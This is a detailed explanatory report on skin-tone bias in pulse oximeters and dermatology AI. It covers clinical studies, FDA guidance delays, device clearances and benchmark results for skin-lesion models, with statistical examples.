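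These two studies were better controlled than the one from 1990, but they made the gap look less urgent. In the US Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *APSF Statement on Pulse Oximetry and Skin Tone*, Feldman and Lane-Fall (2021) point out that the average error on dark skin in the 2005 experiment was at most 0.93 points at saturations above 80%. A patient whose saturation is below 80% needs urgent help whether the display shows 75% or 79%, so a doctor could reasonably conclude that the error would seldom change a decision.

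### What hospital records showed in 2020

In December 2020, Sjoding and colleagues published the study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that changed this view. They used existing hospital records and matched each laboratory measurement of arterial blood with an oximeter reading taken within ten minutes. They counted cases of occult hypoxaemia, which they defined as a true saturation below 88% when the oximeter showed 92–96%.

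A study at the University of Michigan Hospital looked at pulse oximeter readings of 92% to 96% in patients receiving extra oxygen from January to July 2020. True saturation was below 88% for 88 of 749 such readings from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from white patients (3.6%). Adjusting for age, sex and the severity of heart and circulation problems barely changed either rate. In records from intensive care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, the rates were 17.0% for Black patients and 6.2% for white patients.

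For a Black patient in Michigan, a reading of 92–96% was therefore dangerously wrong more than one time in nine. Nobody would have expected errors that common from the laboratory studies. Part of the excess may come from the records. Besides mistimed blood samples and the use of race in place of skin colour, *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry* (2023) points to inconsistent definitions of saturation.

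That study also found that weak blood flow through the finger contributes to the gap, which tests on healthy volunteers with warm hands would not reveal. Researchers lowered volunteers' oxygen under controlled conditions and measured the strength of the flow. When it was weak, the oximeters showed 92–96% despite a true saturation below 88% in 1.1% of cases on light skin, 8.2% on medium skin and 21.1% on dark skin. Weak flow is common in seriously ill people, so the laboratory and hospital results conflict less than they first seemed to.

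The problem also occurred outside intensive care. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* examined records from ordinary wards in US veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2019 and again found more occult hypoxaemia in Black patients. Staff sometimes check an oximeter against one blood sample and then trust it if the two agree. That agreement gave some assurance about later readings for white patients, but less for Black patients.

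### Did the misreadings delay treatment?

During the pandemic, US hospitals commonly gave covid patients remdesivir and dexamethasone once their oxygen saturation fell below 94%, so a reading that was too high could hide a patient's eligibility. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2023) looked for such cases in the records of 186 hospitals owned by HCA Healthcare.

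One study included 8,635 patients whose oximeter read 94% or higher on admission, without extra oxygen. Black patients had 1.46 times the odds of white patients of having a true saturation below 94% that the oximeter missed. Patients whose eligibility for treatment was missed in this way received their first drug after a median of 7.3 hours, compared with 6.5 hours for patients whose oximeter and blood test both showed low oxygen. Their odds of returning to hospital within 30 days were 2.4 times as high (margin of error 1.4 to 4.2). Deaths and length of stay did not differ significantly.

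Overestimated oxygen readings slowed treatment. The link was not significantly stronger in one racial group than in another, but Black patients had these readings more often.

The 0.8-hour delay may overstate or understate the harm. Patients with two low measurements may have received drugs faster because they looked sicker, and the comparison of treatment times did not adjust for overall severity. But only 54% of the eligible patients had a blood test and an oximeter reading close enough in time to compare. Patients would be missing from the data if staff saw a reassuring oximeter reading and decided not to draw blood, and those patients may have waited longest.

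*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found the evidence on differences in clinical harm insufficient for firm conclusions, because the few available studies measured different outcomes in different settings. Those studies did fairly consistently find that patients with occult hypoxaemia fared worse than patients without it. The evidence that the gap exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence of how much harm it has done.

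### What the FDA did

Sjoding and colleagues' study appeared on 17 December 2020. On 25 January 2021, three US senators asked the FDA to review the devices, and on 19 February the agency issued a safety notice. The notice warned that when a cleared oximeter reads 90%, the true saturation is generally between 86% and 94%. It listed skin pigmentation as a cause of error, along with poor circulation, skin temperature, tobacco use and nail polish. The notice could make doctors more careful, but it did not call for any action by manufacturers.

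| Date | FDA step | What it meant for makers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | Guidance on applications to sell oximeters | A recommendation to include a few people with dark skin |
| February 2021 | Safety notice | No new tests |
| May and August 2022 | Funding for two hospital studies that measure skin colour with instruments | No new tests |
| November 2022 | First meeting of outside advisers | No new tests |
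| November 2023 | Discussion paper | A chance to comment |
| February 2024 | Second meeting of outside advisers | No new tests |
| January 2025 | Draft guidance | A chance to comment, with proposed tests not yet in effect |
| Fiscal 2026 | Final version on the "under construction" list | No new tests |
| October 2026 | Final version on the second-tier list for fiscal 2027 | No new tests |

The dates before 2026 come mostly from the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page. The first panel of advisers accepted that the clinical evidence showed worse performance on dark skin and that this put patients at greater risk. According to the FDA notice announcing the draft, the panel also recommended a standard way to assess skin pigmentation and said that oximeters for clinical use should be more accurate in general. The second panel broadly agreed with the FDA's proposed approach. Even so, almost four years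 passed between the safety notice and the draft.

MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had made the draft a priority for fiscal 2024 but missed the September 2024 deadline. Public comments on the draft were due by 10 March 2025. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put pulse oximeters on a list of guidance still under construction, below the priority list and the list of documents to publish as resources permit. The fiscal 2027 agenda moved them up one level, but the guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The 2013 advice remains current until a final version replaces it.

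A final version would not be binding either. According to the FDA's notice, makers may use another approach if it satisfies the law. Device makers usually have good reason to follow guidance, because FDA reviewers consider it when judging applications. The record since 2013 suggests that this gave makers little reason to follow the guidance on skin tone.

### What makers reported after 2013

The FDA publishes a summary of the application when it clears a device for sale. Kadija Ferryman and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health collected 767 of these summaries for pulse oximeters, dated 1996 to 2024, and searched them for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Their study appeared in *JAMA*, and Sleep Review reports the counts.

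| Period | Summaries | With at least one of the terms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2012, before the guidance | 412 | 17 | 4.1% |
| 2013–2015, around its release | 87 | 12 | 13.8% |
| 2016–2024, after it | 268 | 67 | 25.0% |

The share rose sixfold, so the guidance probably had some effect, though growing public attention to the subject after 2020 could also have contributed. Three quarters of the recent summaries contain none of the terms.

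Sleep Review concludes that most makers still do not comply with the guidance, but a word search cannot prove this. A summary is a short public extract from a much longer application, and the maker may have tested dark-skinned volunteers without mentioning it there. The maker may also have sought clearance for a small change, such as a new cable, that needed no new test on people. Conversely, a summary that contains the word "ethnicity" may describe a test with hardly any dark-skinned participants. Ferryman and colleagues found that many of the summaries with a search term described people's skin only as "dark" or "light", or gave only their race or ethnicity.

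Hospitals and patients could not have learned from 201 of the 268 recent device summaries whether the maker had tested the device on dark skin. The FDA had cleared all of those devices without requiring the makers to publish that information.

### How an old gap passes to a new device

Medical oximeters reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate, but does not have to prove from scratch that the new device is safe and effective. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an earlier model, and so on back through several generations.

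Suppose a company obtained clearance in 1995 for an oximeter that reads 1.5 points too high on dark skin and correctly on light skin. Nobody measured this gap, because nearly all the volunteers had light skin, and the A<sub>RMS</sub> was well under 3. In 2008 another company submits a device with the same gap and names the 1995 oximeter as its predicate. The two devices have the same purpose, the same two colours of light and similar A<sub>RMS</sub> figures, so the new one counts as equivalent. In 2019 a third company names the 2008 device as its predicate. All three devices have clearance, though no reviewer ever decided that a 1.5-point gap was acceptable.

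Each maker still calibrates its product against blood samples, so the clearance route doesn't copy the error itself. A company that recruits varied volunteers and uses better LEDs may build an oximeter that reads nearly the same on all skin, and that device would also be equivalent to the 1995 model. The route does carry forward the level of performance that a new product must match, and for decades no one measured that level separately for dark skin, so good and bad models have the same clearance.

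The FDA's 2025 draft guidance could raise the standard for future applications by asking makers to show that the gap between skin tones is small, even if the older device used for comparison has a larger one. But guidance is not binding, so a company could still argue that it only has to match an older device that has the gap. Oximeters already on the market also keep their clearance. According to MedTech Dive, the draft recommends that their makers test them for differences between skin tones and submit the results as new 510(k) applications, but does not require this.

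The agency has considered changing the 510(k) route. Its fiscal 2026 "under construction" list also included guidance on how to choose a predicate and on when a 510(k) application should include clinical data. Either guidance could have made it harder to use a device with a known gap as the standard for a new one.

### Which explanations fit the dates?

Some doctors did not know about the gap. Feldman and Lane-Fall found no description of it in the major textbooks of medicine, surgery and emergency medicine, although anaesthesiology textbooks did include it. A doctor on an ordinary ward could have relied on oximeters for a whole career without hearing of the problem. Manufacturers had much less excuse for not knowing, since Jubran and Tobin had addressed their 1990 recommendation to them, and the studies of 2005 and 2007 named the companies whose devices they tested. The FDA knew by 2013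 at the latest, because it included skin pigmentation in its guidance that year.

A better explanation for the years before 2020 is that specialists thought the effect was too small to matter. Laboratory averages supported this view. As late as June 2021, Feldman and Lane-Fall wrote that laboratory data did not suggest an error large enough to affect decisions until saturation fell below 80%, though they expected hospital results to differ. *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation*, a meta-analysis, found that hospital oximeters read on average 1.52 points too high in Black patients, with a likely range of 0.95 to 2.09. Even so, the approved accuracy measure, A<sub>RMS</sub>, was around 2 or lower, within the FDA's limit of 3. The meta-analysis rated this evidence as low in certainty.

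But this belief didn't account for the one early study of whether the error mattered in practice. Jubran and Tobin showed in 1990 that, at a target of 92%, the error left half of their Black patients short of oxygen. Their sample was small, so a larger study of patients was the obvious next step. The 2007 paper recommended one, but the large comparison that drew wide attention came 13 years later.

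Voluntary testing explains why so many summaries do not mention skin tone, and Ferryman said the Johns Hopkins figures "underscore the limits of voluntary guidance alone". It does not explain the gap, because two dark-skinned volunteers in ten are too few for A<sub>RMS</sub> to reveal one. If the FDA had made the 2013 test compulsory, more summaries would probably have mentioned skin tone, but most of the same devices would probably still have reached the market.

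*Skin Pigmentation Influence on Pulse Oximetry Accuracy*, a literature review, found only 41 studies that met its criteria between 1976 and 2022, fewer than one a year, and at least five of them date from 2021 or 2022. This scarcity of research helps explain why the view that the error was small survived for so long. But the data existed, at least in the last decade. Sjoding and colleagues took their larger set of records from 2014 and 2015, and the veterans' hospital records began in 2013, so researchers with access to these records could have found the gap years before the pandemic. Covid gave them a reason to look, because millions of people with the same illness were being sent home, admitted or treated according to whether their oximeter reading was above or below a cutoff of 92% or 94%.

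After December 2020, most of these explanations no longer apply. Doctors, senators and the FDA knew about the gap, the agency's advisers considered it a risk to patients, and new studies appeared every few months. Some of the delay came from real scientific disagreements over how to record skin tone, how large a gap to tolerate and how many volunteers a test needs. But they do not fully explain it, since the FDA had settled on a proposal by January 2025 and had received the comments on it two months later.

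## Is the gap closed in the pulse oximeters now in use?

The gap remains in the cheap fingertip oximeters that people use at home. Whether it is closed in hospital monitors seems to depend on the model, and the evidence is thinner. Medtronic, Philips and Masimo each announced FDA clearance for a new oximetry product in 2026, but the accuracy claims for these products come from the companies.

### The oximeters the NHS sent home

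The best evidence on pulse oximeters already in use is EXAKT, a study of five NHS fingertip models. The National Institute for Health and Care Research funded it after the NHS raised concerns about the oximeters' accuracy, and Martin and colleagues ran it in 24 English intensive care units from June 2022 to August 2024. Just before a routine arterial blood sample, staff put two of the oximeters on fingers of the same hand and recorded the readings once they settled. This produced 11,018 readings, each paired with a blood measurement. Staff measured skin tone with four spectrophotometer readings from the back of the hand. Of the 903 patients, 150 were in the darkest category, with an ITA below −30°.

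All five models read too high when saturation was low and too low when it was high. Dark skin added its 0.6 to 1.5 points on top of that, whatever the saturation. The extra points could therefore make a reading better or worse, as in this invented example of a device that shows one point more on dark skin:

| True saturation | Reading on light skin | Reading on dark skin | More accurate on |
|---|---|---|---|
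| 98% | 97% | 98% | Dark skin |
| 94% | 94% | 95% | Light skin |
| 90% | 91% | 92% | Light skin |

Two thirds of the blood samples in EXAKT had a saturation above 94%, where the extra points often helped. They did harm in the smaller number of samples taken when a patient needed attention.

Martin and colleagues counted a miss when the true saturation was 92% or lower but the oximeter showed more than 94%, above the NHS alert level. Depending on the model, the miss rate was 1.2% to 26.9% for a typical patient with light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for a typical patient with dark skin. The same model had the highest rate in both groups. Each model's miss rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high for dark skin as for light skin.

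The two ranges overlap, so a dark-skinned patient with the best model was less likely to have low oxygen saturation missed than a light-skinned patient with the worst. The NHS could have reduced missed cases among dark-skinned patients by choosing differently from these five models. But the models with few misses tended to read low on everyone and raised more false alarms. All five also had a gap between light and dark skin. They tended to be worse at separating low from adequate oxygen on dark skin at any alert level, so a different alert level for dark-skinned patients would not have made the devices equally good for everyone.

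The setting limits how far these figures apply to people at home. Critically ill patients often have weak blood flow in the fingers, which widens the gap, so it may be smaller in someone with covid who is well enough to stay at home. But trained staff placed the clips and waited for a stable reading, which patients at home may not do. The miss rates are also less certain than the average errors. Only 891 of the 5,656 blood samples had a saturation of 92% or lower, which left between 273 and 427 low readings for each model across all skin tones. Each model's miss rate on dark skin is therefore a rough estimate, though the direction was the same in all five.

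Each patient also wore a hospital oximeter throughout, which guided treatment. The researchers did not assess its accuracy.

### Do hospital monitors have the same gap?

Studies of hospital devices have had conflicting results. Martin and colleagues cite two earlier studies that each took simultaneous readings and blood samples from about 400 patients. Measurement bias was greater on darker skin in the study of intensive care patients, but skin tone had no effect in the study of inpatients and outpatients in Australia and New Zealand. Researchers in both studies judged skin tone subjectively, which probably put some people in the wrong group and could have hidden a real difference.

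Medical Economics (2025) describes the first results of INSPIRE, a study of Masimo's hospital oximeter, SET. The study compares SET readings with arterial blood samples during routine hospital care and measures skin color with a colorimeter, so subjective judgement cannot explain the results. Among the first 50 of 502 planned patients, A<sub>RMS</sub> was 1.47, the median bias was under one point, and the researchers found no meaningful difference between light and dark skin. Nearly 40% of the samples came from periods of weak blood flow, so the result does not depend on good blood flow.

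If the 50 patients were split equally between light and dark skin, and people's average errors varied with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about half a point either way. A measured difference close to zero would rule out a gap of 1.5 points but might not rule out one of 0.5. With all 502 patients, the margin would be about 0.2 points.

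Masimo's other evidence is a study led by its own chief science officer and chief medical officer. According to Fierce Biotech's *Masimo's pulse oximeter is accurate for both Black and white patients*, the study compared 39 Black and 36 white people using more than 7,000 measurements, and A<sub>RMS</sub> was 1.42 for the Black participants and 1.35 for the white ones. Medtronic, which sells the competing Nellcor oximeters, warns in an information sheet against drawing conclusions about the darkest skin from people with medium skin or from self-reported race. Medtronic benefits if buyers doubt its rival's studies, but the warning is sound.

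The most likely explanation for the conflict is that some hospital oximeters have the gap and others do not. SET may be one of the better ones. Martin and colleagues describe a pilot in which a different team tested an FDA-cleared critical care oximeter on 12 intensive care patients, using the same spectrophotometer as EXAKT. The oximeter considerably overestimated saturation in the five patients with dark skin. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* (2022) compared 9,023 oximeter readings with blood samples and found at least one episode of occult hypoxaemia in 21.1% of Black patients and 15.6% of white patients. Like many hospital studies, it grouped patients by race, not skin tone.

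The makers and their critics also disagree over how large a difference matters. In *A Message from our Founder/CEO on Racial Bias and Pulse Oximetry*, Masimo reports testing more than 2,000 people, over half of them with darker skin, and calls a difference in measurement bias of less than one point insignificant. Whether that is right depends on the device's scatter. For the patient in the earlier example, whose true saturation is 91% with an alert at 94%, a device with a scatter of 2.5 points misses the case 20% of the time if it reads 0.9 points high and 11.5% of the time if it has no measurement bias. If the scatter is only 1.4 points, the miss rates are 6.7% and 1.6%. The more precise device misses far fewer cases in both groups, so patients with dark skin would be better off with it. But it would not close the gap, because its miss rate is still about four times as high for the group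 on which it reads high.

### How the gap enters a diagnosis

Some diagnoses are calculated from oximeter readings, so an inaccurate reading can lead to an inaccurate diagnosis. One example is obstructive sleep apnoea, in which the airway repeatedly narrows or closes during sleep. Doctors grade its severity by the apnoea–hypopnoea index, the number of times per hour that breathing stops (apnoeas) or becomes shallow (hypopnoeas).

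Two definitions of a hypopnoea are in common use (*Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis*, 2025). Both require airflow to fall by 30%. One also requires the oximeter reading to fall by at least 4 points, while the other requires either a fall of 3 points or a brief arousal in the brain-wave recording. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, and many private insurers recognise only the 4-point rule.

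The error caused by pigment grows as saturation falls, so it does not fully cancel when one reading is subtracted from another, as a constant error would. Suppose a sleeper's true saturation drops from 95% to 90.5%, and the device reads 0.5 points high at the start and 1.3 points high at the end. The recorded drop is 3.7 points instead of 4.5, and the event does not count.

Ali Azarbarzin of Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, and colleagues looked for this effect in two long-running US studies, the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA) and the Sleep Heart Health Study. They published the results in the *American Journal of Respiratory and Critical Care Medicine*. The researchers identified breathing events from airflow alone, then calculated the share that met the 4-point rule. That share was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in MESA and 20% lower in the Sleep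 Heart Health Study, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026).

A reduction of that size matters most for people near a cut-off. For example, a patient might have one apnoea and ten episodes of shallow breathing an hour, with 45% of those episodes meeting the 4-point rule. The index is then 5.5, just above the usual minimum of 5 for a diagnosis. If the share were a fifth lower, at 36%, the index would be 4.6 and the patient would get no diagnosis. The patient could also have trouble getting treatment paid for under the insurers' rule.

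Azarbarzin and colleagues also scored severity by how the heart rate responded to each event, and found no comparable racial difference. That makes it less likely that Black participants had milder breathing disturbances. In Black participants, the heart-rate score was associated with cardiovascular events or death in both studies, while the oxygen-based scores had no significant association. Azarbarzin wants the measurements to be accurate for all patients and does not propose different diagnostic thresholds by race.

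The evidence against the oximeter is still indirect. An overnight sleep study includes no arterial blood samples, so nobody can check whether the true drops in oxygen were the same in both groups. The recordings are also old. Those from the Sleep Heart Health Study date from the 1990s, and current equipment may behave differently.

Other sleep research has not settled the question. In *Disparities in objective sleep measures among individuals who have undergone polysomnographic studies*, Black patients' average recorded saturation was 1.6 points higher than white patients' after adjustment, close to the largest difference in EXAKT, but the index did not differ meaningfully. That could mean the oximeters did not affect the count, or that Black patients had more events and the oximeters hid some of them. In the 2025 comparison of the two hypopnoea rules, the effect of switching rules on diagnosis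 differed by sex but not by race. This is a weak test of the oximeter, because an error that hides some 4-point drops also hides some 3-point ones.

The finding itself is not new. The American Thoracic Society publicised an early version, based on 1,955 MESA participants, in May 2023.

### The new products of 2026

Medtronic (2026) announced in June that the FDA had cleared a Nellcor system with a new processor, Nell-EQ. Nellcor had the widest gap of the three brands in the 2005 volunteer experiment. The new processor uses characteristics of the patient's signal and of the sensor to calculate saturation, and Medtronic said that its clinical studies had included people across the full range of skin tones. The FDA had also placed the system in its Safer Technologies Program, which is for devices it can reasonably expect to be safer than those already available, but admission does not prove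 that a device is safer.

In January, Medtronic reported that Nell-EQ's accuracy was better than the threshold in the FDA's draft guidance. If that threshold is the limit on A<sub>RMS</sub>, many existing devices already meet it, so a buyer would need the figures for each skin tone group to know what the new processor changes.

Philips followed in July with a reusable clip sensor that has improved internal optics. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) gives the company's figures as an A<sub>RMS</sub> of 1.6 and a variation in accuracy of less than 0.5% between light and dark skin, at saturations of 85% to 100%. Whether the second figure shows that the gap has closed depends on what Philips compared. If it compared measurement bias, the difference is well within the FDA's proposed limit of 1.5 points.

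If it compared A<sub>RMS</sub>, a considerable gap could remain. Suppose a sensor has no bias on light skin but reads 1.2 points high on dark skin, with a scatter of 1.4 points in both groups. A<sub>RMS</sub> would be 1.4 for light skin and 1.8 for dark skin, a difference of less than half a point. If the groups were equal in size, their combined A<sub>RMS</sub> would be 1.6, the same as the company's. The range of 85% to 100% also leaves out the low saturations where the error from pigment tends to be largest.

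Masimo (2026), now owned by Danaher, announced the clearance of smartSET on 17 October and called it a "breakthrough innovation". The announcement's headline is about outcomes for critical patients, and Masimo says its older SET devices had no significant gap.

Clearance does not show that these products are equally accurate for all skin tones, and no outside group appears to have published a test of any of the three. Medtronic says each Nellcor system passed a preliminary validation for all skin tones at Open Oximetry, an independent testing project. But the company describes those systems as meeting the 2013 FDA guidance and the 2017 ISO standard, and it warns that results from healthy volunteers may not match results from patients.

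Most of the 34 oximeters in the laboratory comparison did not read higher on dark skin, so the gap is closed on a benchmark for some models. So far, only the makers' claims indicate that it is closed in new products. The gap remains in the oximeters now in use, and even a perfect new model would take years to change that.

### Why the old devices stay

Hospitals throw away an oximeter's adhesive finger sensor after one patient, but the monitor that holds the processor can stay on the ward for many years. A fix in the sensor, such as Philips's clip, can therefore spread quickly if existing monitors accept it. Medtronic's fix, Nell-EQ, is in the processor, so each monitor needs the new processor before its readings change. Hospitals may be able to keep their stock of sensors, because Medtronic tested Nell-EQ with sensors already on the market.

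Replacing old monitors can be slow. If a hospital replaces a tenth of its monitors every year and buys only corrected ones from 2027, half will still be old at the end of 2031, and the last old one will go in 2036. Buying uncorrected models in the meantime, because they are cheaper or match the hospital's other equipment, adds to the delay.

A software update could shorten the wait if the monitor's hardware can run the new calculation. It could change the calibration or the signal processing, but it could not narrow the band of wavelengths the LED emits, so in some devices it would remove only part of the error. The maker would also have to develop the update for old monitors when it could sell new ones, and a change that could significantly affect accuracy generally needs a new clearance. The battery-powered clips that people keep at home usually cannot receive updates.

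Many of those clips never went through clearance. The FDA reviews prescription oximeters and requires clinical tests of their accuracy, but companies can sell oximeters without that review as wellness or sports products if they make no medical claims. Martin and colleagues note that some cheap models have proved too inaccurate for regulatory approval. The UK's medicines and devices regulator does not approve oximeters directly. It expects makers to follow the ISO standard, but compliance is not mandatory. Stricter clearance rules would therefore not affect a large part of the home market, including devices that people bought during the pandemic and still have.

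Until better devices replace the old ones, doctors and patients have to work around the error. Martin and colleagues advise giving more weight to the trend in a patient's readings than to any single reading, particularly in people with darker skin, and considering other clinical signs. Subtracting a fixed amount from readings on dark skin would not work, because the error varies with the device model and the patient's oxygen saturation. A correction that suits one of the five NHS models would be wrong for another, and the person reading the display often can't find out which correction their device needs.

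## Were the skin tone gaps in dermatology AI closed after they were published?

Researchers have closed the gap on one well-known image set, and a few newer systems show little or no gap on others. Nobody knows whether it has closed in the products that doctors use, because the published tests of those products include too few cancers on dark skin.

In 2018, before the gaps were measured, Adamson and Smith cautioned that software trained on unrepresentative pictures could fail patients with dark skin. In 2021 Groh and colleagues published Fitzpatrick17k, a set of 16,577 photographs sorted by Fitzpatrick skin type, which had 3.6 times as many images of the two lightest types as of the two darkest. The photographs came from online atlases, and the cancers in them were not confirmed by biopsy, so when a model disagrees with a diagnosis label, either could be wrong.

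### A test set built to measure the gap

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, solved the label problem by building a new image set, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI). They searched ten years of records from Stanford's clinics for lesions that staff had photographed and then biopsied, so each one had a pathology report showing whether it was cancer. The set has 656 images: 208 of skin types I–II, 241 of types III–IV and 207 of types V–VI.

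For each lesion on dark skin, the team looked for one on light skin with the same diagnosis, from a patient of the same sex and similar age, photographed within the same three years. Without this matching, a gap might only reflect harder diagnoses or older phone cameras. The matched groups had 49 cancers on light skin and 48 on dark skin.

The team tested three models that separate cancers from harmless lesions. ModelDerm, available through an online interface, was trained on images of white and Asian patients. DeepDerm, which the team built following a published method, and HAM 10000, named after its training images, were both trained mostly on images of white patients.

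The table gives each model's AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Original test | All DDI images | Types I–II | Types V–VI | Types I–II after fine-tuning | Types V–VI after fine-tuning |
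|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 | – | – |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

All three models did much worse on DDI than on their original tests, and worse on dark skin than on light skin. DeepDerm did no better than chance on dark skin. The gap between skin tones was even wider for missed cancers. ModelDerm caught 41% of the cancers on light skin (about 20 of 49) and 12% of those on dark skin (about 6 of 48). DeepDerm caught about 34 of the cancers on light skin and 11 of those on dark skin. HAM10000 labelled most lesions benign regardless of skin tone, because the cutoff for calling a lesion malignant that suited its original images did not suit the DDI images.

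Three dermatologists judged the same photographs, and their majority vote identified 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% on dark skin. Dermatologists have more information when they examine a patient in person, and Daneshjou and colleagues make no claim about how well dermatologists do in general. But many developers train their models on labels that dermatologists assign from photographs. If the labels miss more cancers on dark skin, the models learn to miss them too.

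The team then fine-tuned DeepDerm and HAM 10000 on DDI images. Both models improved on all skin tones, but most on dark skin, where they ended up performing slightly better than on light skin. They also beat the three dermatologists on types V–VI. Training methods designed to make a model fairer without new images had not narrowed DeepDerm's gap, which suggests that the missing images were a large part of the problem.

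### Why this closed the gap only on a benchmark

The fine-tuned models were research versions that no clinic used. Daneshjou and colleagues could not fine-tune ModelDerm, the one model that outsiders could use online, because they did not have its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The study therefore left ModelDerm unchanged.

The training and test images also came from the same clinics, where staff usually took the photographs with a clinic smartphone from about 15 centimetres away. A model adapted to these images may do worse on images from elsewhere. Clinicians had judged every lesion in the set worth a biopsy, so it contains few of the plainly harmless moles that a screening tool would mostly be used on.

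The models closed the gap, though their performance was modest. An AUC of 0.74 means that the model ranks a harmless lesion above a cancer about one time in four. Equal scores on light and dark skin are an improvement, but neither fine-tuned model matched its original test result of about 0.9.

### Tests of newer systems

Later research has continued to find the gap. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pooled studies and found that AUC was on average 0.07 lower on darker skin. One reason may be that developers still use the same image data. According to *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, current mainstream models rely heavily on a few open image archives in which skin types IV–VI are scarce.

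Newer systems, such as SkinGPT-4, often combine an image model with a language model so they can describe a rash in words and suggest a diagnosis. For *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (Nijjer, Bui and colleagues, 2025), dermatologists rated SkinGPT-4's answers on 300 cases of common diseases such as eczema and psoriasis. Its diagnostic accuracy differed by 10 percentage points between the lightest and darkest skin, and the rated usefulness of its answers to patients differed by 15.

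Nijjer and colleagues then trained a version of the model to choose among six diseases, using cases spread evenly across the skin types. Its scores were 0.83 for types I and II, 0.76 for type III and about 0.90 for types IV to VI, so the gap reversed. This is weak evidence, because the study was small and its fairness figures are inconsistent. For example, the paper gives SkinGPT-4's average parity across skin types as 0.10 in one place and 0.531 in another.

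*Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) describes a model designed to narrow the gap. On Fitzpatrick17k, the model scored 41.4% for its worst-performing skin type. On DDI, its lowest accuracy was five times that of standard multimodal models, but theirs may have been very low.

General-purpose models have a more basic problem, which is low accuracy on real patients. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which newer models have since overtaken, on three public image sets and 5,811 hospital consultations. GPT-4.1's top three diagnoses included the right one for 32% of the Fitzpatrick17k images and 49% of the images in another public set, but for only 25% of the hospital cases. Adding the referring doctor's notes raised this to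 39%, though misleading notes also led the models to wrong diagnoses.

The main results of that study do not separate skin tones, but they show why closing the gap on a public dataset should not reassure a hospital. Severe conditions made up 44% of the hospital cases and about 19% of the public ones, and most of the models were less accurate on severe cases.

### Why more images may not be enough

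*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* argues that demographic balance alone does not resolve the problem, because the lesion types, the kind of image and the way doctors confirmed each diagnosis also matter. By that argument, collecting more pictures of dark skin, the obvious remedy after the DDI result, would not be enough.

In the DDI study, leaving out uncommon diseases raised the AUC from 0.65 to 0.74 for ModelDerm, from 0.56 to 0.64 for DeepDerm and from 0.67 to 0.71 for HAM 10000. ModelDerm then had no gap between light and dark skin, but the other two models still had one. So part of what looked like a skin tone gap in ModelDerm came from the mix of diseases. The same model could show a gap in a clinic that sees many rare conditions and none in a clinic with ordinary cases.

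Redness is harder to photograph on dark skin, and a camera's automatic colour balance can distort the redness it does capture. If dermatologists label these photographs by eye, adding thousands more may add many unreliable labels. Biopsies give reliable labels for suspicious lesions, but doctors rarely biopsy lesions that look harmless.

DermaSensor and DERM, the two products discussed below, do not assess lesions on the palms and soles. People with black or brown skin are more likely to have lesions there, and these carry a higher risk of cancer. Even if a company closed the gap among the lesions its product accepts, a doctor would still have to notice many of the cancers that matter most to patients with dark skin.

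The hardest problem is that skin cancer is much rarer in people with dark skin. The UK figures here come from *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS. Dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and 6% of those turn out to be cancer, or about 43,000 cases. Fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups, so urgent referrals across the whole country would yield at most about 220 cancers a year in these groups, including those on palms and soles.

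### What ten cancers can show

With so few cases, a study may find only ten cancers on dark skin. If the software misses one, the measured miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well.

The upper end is the miss rate *p* at which one miss or none would happen only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> + 10*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>9</sup> = 0.025

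The 95% confidence interval for the software's miss rate on dark skin runs from 0.3% to 44.5%, so the study's results are consistent with software that is nearly perfect or that misses almost half of all cancers on dark skin.

| Cancers | Missed | Measured miss rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.3% to 44.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 5% to 18% |
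| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 8% to 12% |

The top row matters because companies like to report that their product missed no cancers. A product that catches all ten cancers in a test could still have a true miss rate of nearly one in three.

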